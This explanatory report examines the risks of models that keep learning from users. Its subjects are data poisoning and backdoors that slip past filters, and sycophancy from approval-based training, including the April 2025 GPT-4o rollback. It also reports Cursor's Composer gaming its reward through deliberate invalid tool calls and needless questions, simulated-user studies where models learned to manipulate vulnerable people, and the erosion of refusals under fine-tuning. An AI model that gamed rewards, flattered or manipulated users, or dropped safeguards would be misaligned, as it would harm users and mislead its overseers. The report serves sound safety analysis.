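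Developers also commonly score training data for quality and keep only the best. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this keeps poison out. Filtering removed many openly harmful examples, which tend to score poorly. Malicious examples that looked harmless scored about as well as ordinary data, so a filter strict enough to remove them would also discard much of the good data. In one case, a filter discarded harmless examples faster than harmful ones, which raised the share of harmful material in the remaining data.

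The researchers then fine-tuned models on examples that had passed the filter, and the models became more willing to give harmful answers. When they designed poison to score well, over 90% of the examples they had developed from harmful material survived a filter that discarded 90% of the data. This is the clearest evidence that screened data can still do damage, but it concerns filtering by quality score, and many developers also use a separate safety filter.

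Votes may be easier to protect than text, because a developer can ask several people to judge the same thing. Ju and colleagues checked whether users' past labels were reliable, which helped them remove trolls from their data, and Shuster and colleagues found that such methods do little harm when everyone is honest. But a large, coordinated group whose members agree with each other can overwhelm these methods. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) had several users rate each message and then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts items into hidden groups by the pattern of their ratings. It recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when most raters were trolls, provided the trolls were consistent. This works because ratings from a consistent liar are nearly as informative as ratings from an honest user, once the analysis has separated the two.

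The method is cheap, but it depends on many people rating the same message. This rarely happens in private conversations, because users seldom see the same answer. A developer would have to show one person's exchange to others or collect extra ratings on prepared examples, and either would reduce the speed and variety that make live learning attractive.

### Whom the damage reaches and how long it lasts

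In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the attacker damaged only the attacker's own copy of the model, and only for one conversation. Even within that copy, the damage was narrow. With the conversation deleted, the adapter raised single-answer compliance with the final request of its own script from 1% to 8%, but with the final requests of the other 99 scripts only to 2.1%.

Keeping what a model learns from each user in a separate adapter is a strong defence against poisoning. An attacker who poisons one adapter can't change anyone else's answers, and the provider can delete it. This does not prevent all harm to others, because an attacker who gets dangerous instructions out of a weakened model can still use them. Frozen models already carry this risk, but learning from users makes it somewhat worse.

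How well isolation protects users also depends on who supplies the training text. If a company shares one adapter among its staff, a single employee could poison it for colleagues. An AI agent that reads emails and web pages could expose its owner's adapter to strangers' writing if the system trains on everything the agent reads. Isolation also prevents one person's correction from helping anyone else.

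When all users share one updated model, poisoning can affect all of them. If a developer had released the Zephyr model that Hillel and colleagues poisoned, every user would have received the insecure code. How long the damage would last depends partly on what the developer trains the model on next. Souly and colleagues kept training some of their poisoned models on clean text and found that the backdoor slowly weakened, at rates that varied with how they had planted it. A developer who keeps adding clean data might therefore weaken some backdoors without knowing they were there.

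But a backdoor that seems to be gone may return. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. They poisoned the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, then trained it on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The backdoor almost disappeared when the preference data was clean, but returned when that data was poisoned too. With one training method, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both succeeded.

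The paper concludes that developers who examine each stage separately will underestimate the danger. That could be a serious problem for live learning, where training never finishes and each update builds on the last. Every batch might pass inspection while the model gradually drifts in a way no single batch would have caused. The experiments covered no more than three stages, each with a different training method, so they did not test whether hundreds of small, similar updates would add up in the same way.

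### Periodic retraining has the same weakness and more time

Most of this evidence also shows risks in how frontier developers already train their models. Hillel and colleagues poisoned votes that were used in an ordinary offline training run, and Souly and colleagues added their 250 documents before the models had any users. A company that freezes its deployed model but trains the next one on public chats is still exposed to poisoning.

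The developer has the advantage of moving second. Souly and colleagues defend publishing their results partly by arguing that the attacker has to choose the poisoned material first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. If a developer retrains every few months and researchers describe a new attack in March, the developer can search the conversations it collected in January before training on them. Cursor produces a new checkpoint about every five hours, so it has far less time to learn about an attack before training on the poisoned data. If a system updates after each message, its developer has no finished version to examine before the system answers the next one.

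The extra time helps only as much as the inspection does, and inspecting data has the limits described above. Testing the finished model also helps, but a backdoored model behaves normally until it meets its trigger, and testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to type it by chance. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poison that survived 11 defences applied to the data, and recommends adding audits of the trained model and methods that look inside it. A system that learns after every message has no time for either, so its developer would have to trust the automatic screen or keep each user's updates away from everyone else.

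## What goes wrong when a model learns from user approval

Honest users can make a model worse by rewarding the answers they enjoy, whereas data poisoning requires someone who wants the model to misbehave. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' ratings. The new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Cursor, however, has trained its coding models on users' reactions several times a day and reports that they improved. Both companies turned users' reactions into a reward signal, so the results probably differed because of what the users were reacting to.

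### How a click becomes a reward

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key or ignores it and keeps typing. Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

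0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. Training that raises the average reward teaches the model to stay silent whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Cursor's real formula also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

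To turn these scores into weight changes, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. The model varies its suggestions somewhat at random, and training then makes the well-rewarded ones more likely and the badly rewarded ones less likely. In symbols, the direction in which to move the weights θ is:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the suggestion, π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion, R is the reward, and E means the average over many cases. The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the model that is being trained. Once an update changes the weights, the old clicks no longer meet that condition, so Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect more. This gives Cursor a technical reason to release quickly.

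Chatbots need a more complicated reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training stage in which the model writes answers and the company scores them using a weighted total of several signals, including whether the answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Developers also commonly train a separate preference model to predict from people's past choices which answers they would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward.

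The weight given to each signal matters as much as the signals themselves. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the developer's main signal and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-up, while a gushing answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the developer multiplies the thumbs-up score by 0.2 before adding it to the main score, the frank answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.78. If the multiplier is 0.5, the gushing answer scores higher, 1.05 to 0.95, even though the main signal's scores have not changed.

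### Why approval differs from benefit

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it flatters people or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found this behaviour in five AI assistants and traced it partly to human raters and preference models that sometimes favoured sycophantic answers.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that people approve of advice that may harm them. The researchers ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to endorse their behaviour or not to. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version came away about one point more convinced that they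 had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, so training on those ratings would have made the chatbot more flattering.

The study measured what people intended to do straight after the chat and did not check whether they later apologised. The researchers also heard only one side of each quarrel, so some participants may have been right. The other experiment partly addresses the second problem by using written disputes in which an online community had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Its effects were larger, about two points on feeling right and one and a half on willingness to make amends, though participants were only imagining themselves in the situation.

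*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. An automatic classifier identified conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, made moral judgments for the user, or took over personal decisions, such as by scripting messages to a partner word for word. All three types received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

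Ratings dropped for some conversations that showed signs of actual harm. Users who had sent a message drafted by Claude and regretted it gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, but conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still scored above average. People can mark down an answer for harm they have noticed. Those who have just come to believe something false don't know they have been harmed, so collecting more ratings would not fix the problem.

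These findings have limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and the researchers could not see how the same person would have rated a better answer. They also tested a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 prompts written to invite bad advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt. Selecting the answers the preference model scored highest did not much change how often answers encouraged unhealthy reliance. So a broader reward signal need not share the bias in raw thumbs-up data, although this one did little to correct it.

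Even the most common severe problem, the risk of distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations in the main part of the study. Harm that rare barely changes an average rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained language models on approval from simulated users, as few as 2% of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to identify those users and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Simulated users are not people, and the experiment doesn't show that any commercial chatbot does this, but it does mean that good average ratings are weak evidence that a model treats everyone well.

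### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Its engineers typically test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine the promising ones into a single candidate model. For the April 2025 update, these included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

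One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It had also seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

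The candidate then went through several checks:

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, using prepared questions | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm that a malicious user could cause, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Passed, but without a test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users liked it |
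| Expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation with experienced staff | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the disagreement in more detail. OpenAI had narrowed many versions down to a handful and compared them in the A/B test. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish in its praise, and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the problem. OpenAI's own account is milder, and says that staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not made it an explicit part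 of hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style.

A few experienced people disliked talking to the model, but its test results were good and OpenAI decided to release it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.

Users complained almost at once. When someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT told them that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

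A short first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to revise its training and system prompts, and to let users choose among several default personalities. The longer account of 2 May, quoted above, promised changes to the release process:

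- OpenAI would treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and add tests for sycophancy.
- Some volunteers would be able to try a new version before its general release.
- The company would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

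Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix and considered this a problem for the whole industry.

It is uncertain how much the thumbs signal was to blame. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weights of the reward signals or reports a test in which engineers removed one change at a time. The reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries also suggests that the problem began earlier. In March, company leaders were already receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would include GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored. The signal added in April therefore can't explain all of the sycophancy, and restoring an earlier version helps only if that version was sound.

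The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases extend well beyond the few days when HH was in use, and nobody has shown how many resulted from training on approval. But they indicate how serious the harm can be when a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people validates whatever they say.

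Commercial pressure to please users also continued after the incident. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model that outside experts judged safer. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Would live learning have made it worse?

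The GPT-4o update was periodic retraining. OpenAI built a candidate, froze it, tested it and decided to release it, and the update still failed. This counts against the idea that a separate release decision makes learning from users safe.

Live learning might still have done worse than the pre-release review that failed. Experienced staff who talked to the model gave the only warning of the problem, and a company that updates its model every few hours would struggle to repeat their check for each version. The offline tests are easy to automate, but they missed the flattery. The A/B test could continue in some form, but it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval.

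Frequent updates could make a growing problem harder to notice, though each would change the model less and a developer could reverse a bad one within hours. People noticed HH partly because ChatGPT's personality changed so abruptly over a weekend. GG had also been too flattering, by Altman's account, and OpenAI had left it in place for a month. A model that became slightly more agreeable with each of several hundred updates might never provoke the kind of outcry that led OpenAI to act.

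### Cursor's two learning loops

Cursor's experience shows that frequent training on user approval can work. Its Tab model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, handling more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor chose to train the model to recognise when it should make no suggestion, rather than add a separate filter to hide poor ones. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used such a filter in 2022. It drew on 11 pieces of information, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion.

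After this training, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came almost entirely from interrupting people less. Programmers would plausibly endorse this modest improvement on reflection.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits code on request, so it can do more damage than an autocomplete tool. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current checkpoint, converts their reactions into reward signals and adjusts all of the model's weights. It runs automatic tests before each release, including its own CursorBench.

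Jackson and colleagues argue that short training cycles improve the training as well as the product. The data comes almost entirely from the model being trained, which lowers the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it stops helping. This is the strongest technical argument for short cycles, and it has some bearing on GPT-4o. Users' ratings of last month's model are a poor guide to how they would react to a new version that flatters them far more. A short cycle would pick up that reaction, but this would help only if users disliked the flattery, and the users in OpenAI's A/B tests did not.

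Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests among people who let the software choose their model. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for answers. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures are also close to the reactions that Cursor trains on, so they share some of the weakness of OpenAI's A/B test. But an edit that survives in a working program is better evidence of benefit than a thumbs-up.

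### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward gaming, which researchers usually call reward hacking, happens when a model earns a high score in a way that its developer did not intend. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, because training makes whatever scores well more common, including behaviour that scores well by accident. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer.

The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so a failed attempt at a hard task brought a negative reward, while an invalid call brought none. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples in the data and counting them as failures.

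The other case was harder to spot because the behaviour looked polite. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward function would eventually have made asking a worse choice than editing. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply. Staff noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise it, although Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new formula.

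The Tab model has a similar incentive by design. It gets zero reward for showing nothing, and Cursor wants it to stay silent when it is unsure. Silence barely disrupts programmers, who can carry on typing. But a Composer user who has asked for a piece of work gets a question instead. A reward that is harmless in one product can be a flaw in another, so a developer can't assume it is safe to copy.

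Jackson and colleagues think that live use makes reward gaming more dangerous but also easier to detect. It is more dangerous because the model can exploit any fault in the way the company collects data or calculates rewards. It is easier to detect because a programmer with a deadline will complain when the model cheats, which doesn't happen on a benchmark. In their view, each attempt at gaming amounts to a bug report. They say that increasing the reward makes a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". But Cheng and colleagues found that people can want flattery, so a chatbot's reward might meet this condition and still not be good for its users.

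Models can also game their rewards when they aren't trained on users. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor trained a later model on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor, which made it more prone to reward gaming. Cursor detected the gaming by using AI tools to monitor the training. Training on real users avoids one problem that Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, described in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He said that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and try tricks there to earn more reward.

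### Why coding is an easier case

Composer typically receives feedback from programmers within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault in the reward can show up the same day. But it may take months to find out whether advice about leaving a husband or confronting an employer was good, and the chatbot usually never receives that information. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for harm was concentrated in such areas, particularly relationships, lifestyle and health.

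Code is also easier to check than advice, because a program runs or fails and tests can catch some errors that the user misses. The reward treats a kept edit as a sign that the code passed these checks, since the programmer has had a chance to try it. But people also keep code with faults they can't see. The attack that taught a model to skip a security check, described in the section on data poisoning, would be hard to detect through kept edits because insecure code often runs well. Even without an attacker, Composer's training could in principle favour such code if users seldom noticed the flaw.

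It also helps that the task is narrow. Cursor can watch a few numbers, such as the share of responses that contain edits, and a sudden change probably means something is wrong. OpenAI had no comparable number for flattery in April 2025. Its users also wanted very different things from one model, and some were in distress when they used it. Programmers, by contrast, generally have to work with the code they accept, so they have a reason to reject code that only looks impressive.

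These advantages could shrink. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users checking in only every few hours or less often. They hope the feedback will be clearer because people will judge a finished result, but there will be less of it and it will arrive more slowly. It is also unclear whether Cursor still runs the Composer loop it described in March 2026. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that SpaceX planned to buy Cursor, and the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, lists Grok rather than Composer.

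A frontier developer could still do the same with its own coding tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell them, and could train only on feedback from those sessions. But the model that writes code may also be the one people consult about their marriages, and a shared update would change how it does both. A separate coding model would avoid that problem, but the developer would have to maintain another model.

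### Learning from the next message

A thumbs-down shows that something was wrong with a response but not what it was. Users often explain the problem in their next message, and Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues use that message directly in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (March 2026). They observe that a model can usually correct itself once the user has complained, so they train it to answer from the start as it would have if it had already seen the complaint.

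In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user objects to the extra words. The software then feeds the model the original question together with the objection, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of its first answer. For each word it computes:

A = log(probability with the user's reply ÷ probability without it)

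Suppose the model originally gave the word "water" a probability of 0.6 and now gives it 0.03. A is then log 0.05, or about −3, so training makes the word much less likely in that position. The word "yes" keeps roughly the same probability, so A is near zero and training barely changes it. If the user changes the subject instead of complaining, A is close to zero almost everywhere, and the model learns very little from the exchange.

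The researchers trained four small models, each with 4 to 8 billion weights, on about 14,000 real conversations between people and older OpenAI models. Others had filtered these conversations for signs of feedback. The researchers then repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with 14,000 conversations chosen at random.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
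| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent, and raw conversations did little harm. Meta's small chatbot, by contrast, became worse when it trained on all of its users' messages. The newer method may do better because it treats the messages as criticism rather than as text to imitate. The smallest model trained this way, Qwen3-4B, improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on mathematics and coding. Its AlpacaEval score dropped to 18.9 when the researchers instead used the ordinary method of training it to copy the old assistants' answers.

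Kleine Buening and colleagues show mathematically that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the hidden preferences of whoever is talking to the model. If that person enjoys flattery, the method should learn to flatter, so it does not solve the problem of approval. Some users in the study by Sharma and colleagues responded to false beliefs with messages such as "you've opened my eyes", and a grateful reply like that would probably reinforce the answer that misled them. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method also learned to cut empty praise for a test profile of a user who disliked it.

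The measurements have a similar weakness. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard-v2 use other language models as judges, so a higher score means that a judge model rated the answers more favorably. None of the tests measured whether the trained models still refused harmful requests.

The researchers also tested live learning for individual users, with language models playing the users. After 50 exchanges, a model that adapted to one simulated user's preferred style beat the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model adjusted to the new ones. In a longer test, it learned three compatible preferences in sequence without losing the earlier ones. However, the judge had instructions to consider style and ignore factual correctness. The results therefore show how quickly a model can learn to please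 someone, but not whether its answers remained true.

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' replies may reward answers that are evasive, misleading or against the developer's rules, and that people could steer a continually adapting model towards unsafe behaviour. Their method cannot distinguish well-meant corrections from hostile ones. They suggest that developers could add principles to the prompt containing the user's reply, to guide how the model interprets the feedback, but they did not test this.

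Cursor has used a related technique in which it writes the feedback itself, so Cursor, rather than its users, decides what counts as a mistake. According to the Indian Express, when Composer 2.5 tried to use an unavailable tool during training, Cursor inserted a short hint listing the available tools and trained the model towards the answer it gave with the hint.

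## Why safety tests stop applying when the model changes

Safety test results describe the weights that were tested, and live learning begins to change those weights as soon as people use the model. The results may still be nearly right a week later and badly wrong after six months, and the developer can't tell how accurate they still are without testing again.

Safety test results can stop applying even without an attacker or a badly designed reward, because a model that improves also differs from the one that was tested. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi raised a version of this concern at Davos in early 2026. She said that students of machine learning hear early on that mixing training with testing is "almost a sin", and that for a model that learns after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

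The argument depends on whether ordinary updates change the behaviour that safety tests measure, and how quickly.

### How an assistant could learn to stop refusing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. In tests before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and explains why. It gives limited help with known security holes, adds warnings, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot passes, and its developer releases it with learning switched on, so its weights change when programmers accept, reject or correct its work.

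Some of those programmers ask for things that look dangerous but aren't. A security consultant wants code that breaks into a network because a client has hired her to test it. CodeBot refuses at first but helps after she objects. Most people who object in this way are honest, and even someone who types "ignore previous instructions" is often an annoyed developer. If the model trains on what satisfies users, thousands of such exchanges make it more likely to give way whenever someone objects.

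Suppose 98 of every 100 people who object are honest and two want to break into someone else's computer. If CodeBot gives way, all 100 are pleased, and the reward signal records 100 successes. The victims of the other two never rate the conversation. At those odds, giving way may well be the right policy for a mild request, but not for malware that could shut down a hospital. Users' approval looks the same in both cases.

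The Initiative describes two other ways the test results could go out of date. CodeBot could learn more about attacking software from security researchers who discuss it legitimately, and the finding that its ability is limited would then be wrong. It could also learn to behave more cautiously in conversations that resemble tests because they use formal wording and systematic questions. Testing again would not fix that, because the new results would also be misleading. This last possibility is the most speculative, since users' reactions would have to reward caution in test-like conversations.

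CodeBot is a thought experiment, so it can't show how fast any of this would happen. The Initiative suggests that a safety test of a learning model has a "half-life", but nobody seems to have measured one. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments.

### What further training does to safety

By the time Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* in 2023, Meta had released its Llama models for anyone to modify, and OpenAI was letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data. The paper reports that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets also weakened models' safety training, though less than harmful data did. This is closer to CodeBot's situation than a poisoning attack is, because nobody needed to intend any harm.

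Later research offers reasons why safety training is so easy to disturb. *SafeAnchor* (2026) summarises work which found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that opens with a refusal will usually carry on refusing, but if an update makes a different opening more likely, there may be little to stop the model from answering. Other work it summarises found that further training pulls models back towards their behaviour before safety training, and that the pull is stronger in larger models. As few as 100 examples chosen to do damage can undo extensive safety training.

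*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) goes further and suggests that the loss is inherent to fine-tuning, not just a result of bad data. The evidence more firmly supports the weaker claim that harmless data can cause the loss. The size of the loss varies with the model, the data and the amount of training.

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes and not tell the user about them. Some of the models then gave hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A coding assistant that learned from its users could receive similar training by accident if programmers kept accepting insecure code.

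Follow-up work suggests that the effect is less common than the early results implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, both with more than 200 billion weights. The effect tended to be more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. Two affected models are weak evidence for a size threshold, but the pattern is worrying for frontier developers, whose models are probably among the largest. By contrast, Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forget less of their knowledge.

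The same study found that models mastered the narrow task before they began to misbehave more generally, so stopping training early prevented the misbehaviour in most cases and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task. Some companies offer fine-tuning without giving customers access to checkpoints saved during training. In that setting, a lower learning rate, which makes the weight changes at each step smaller, removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

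Early stopping is harder to apply to live learning, which has no natural end. A developer could stop the model from learning from one kind of task once it had mastered it, but would first have to notice that it had. A lower learning rate would slow both the damage and the useful learning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a way around this trade-off in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) by varying the training schedule for one narrow task. They found no strong example of a model that did the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

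Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning helped to predict how well the model would behave on that question afterwards. If this also holds for learning from users, a developer could find the questions the model is most likely to handle badly and repeat those after every update. However, the researchers describe some of their signals as only potential, and they studied narrow fine-tuning, not a stream of mixed conversations.

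*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that a single misalignment rate can hide what went wrong, since two models with the same rate may misbehave in entirely different ways. Its benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning, with harmless training data as a control, and covers eight open models and 13 datasets. An automatic test before each release would need similar breadth, because an update could make a model more deceptive and less rude while leaving its overall misalignment rate unchanged.

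All of these experiments involve one round of training on a dataset that somebody chose, whereas live learning would involve hundreds of rounds on whatever users supplied. *SafeAnchor* argues that the loss of safety compounds over successive rounds, and points out that existing defences protect a model through only one. Continual-learning methods can preserve old abilities across many rounds, but according to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, they protect learned tasks and not safety. So there is good evidence that small weight changes can undo safety training, but very little about how fast that would happen in a product whose developer was trying to prevent it.

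### What depends on a fixed model

Several safety practices depend on everyone referring to the same set of weights. A system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, covers one version, and outside evaluators depend on a fixed model even more. A government institute receives a model from its developer, tests it and writes a report. Experts test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon by trying increasingly sophisticated requests and measuring how much dangerous information it provides. If that took two weeks and the model changed every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did, users would have received 67 new versions by the time the experts finished.

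Rushing safety tests can also make them worse. Anthropic once promised to repeat its main safety tests every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that the extra time had produced better tests. It said it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

Tracing the cause of an incident also becomes harder. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually changes it until it discriminates illegally against clients. Courts would have to decide which of the three should pay, when the agent neither intended the change nor could test for it, and the developer knew how to test for it but no longer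 controlled the weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that models with several learning parts can be hard to control, because when something goes wrong "you don't really know who's making the mistakes".

A developer that saved every checkpoint of a shared model could search them for the one where a fault first appeared. If the fault appeared among the past month's 144 checkpoints, the developer could test the middle one, discard the half that didn't contain the change, and repeat. This would find the first faulty checkpoint in about eight tests. The method works only if the fault appeared suddenly and then stayed. If refusals had weakened a little with each update, no single checkpoint would mark the start of the fault.

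Gradual change makes rollback harder. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could return to an earlier version that it considered acceptable. A developer whose model had gradually worsened would have to choose how far back to go, and would lose everything useful that the model had learned since then.

Some test results would stay valid longer than others as the model learned from its users. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. Those results would still hold if the released model's refusals weakened, but the claim that the model is safe because it refuses would be undermined, and OpenAI would have to rely more on monitoring its users. New abilities would make the ability tests out of date, though teaching a model to build a weapon is presumably harder than making it less willing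 to refuse.

Safety test results can become outdated even when a model is frozen. OpenAI treats a one-time test of dangerous abilities as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people find better ways of using it after its release. New tools and notes can also change what the model does. Live learning would make test results go out of date faster.

### What triggers a new assessment

If expiring tests were a firm barrier to live learning, we would expect companies' safety policies or the law to require a new assessment when the weights change. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describe when each company examines a model for severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company intends to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models.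 The EU's AI Act also regulates high-risk systems, meaning AI in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. The last column of the table shows how each text would apply to a model that its developer updates every five hours.

| Text | What triggers a new assessment or report | Effect on a model updated every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | A plausible chance of crossing a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | Probably one assessment when learning is switched on, then few or none |
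| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Every three to six months, or when a public model is significantly more capable than any already analysed | One report for every 430 to 870 checkpoints |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the EU code | Reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, plus a check every six months | One scheduled check for about 870 checkpoints |
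| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification, which excludes changes that the provider planned and documented in advance | No new assessment if the learning stays within the plan |
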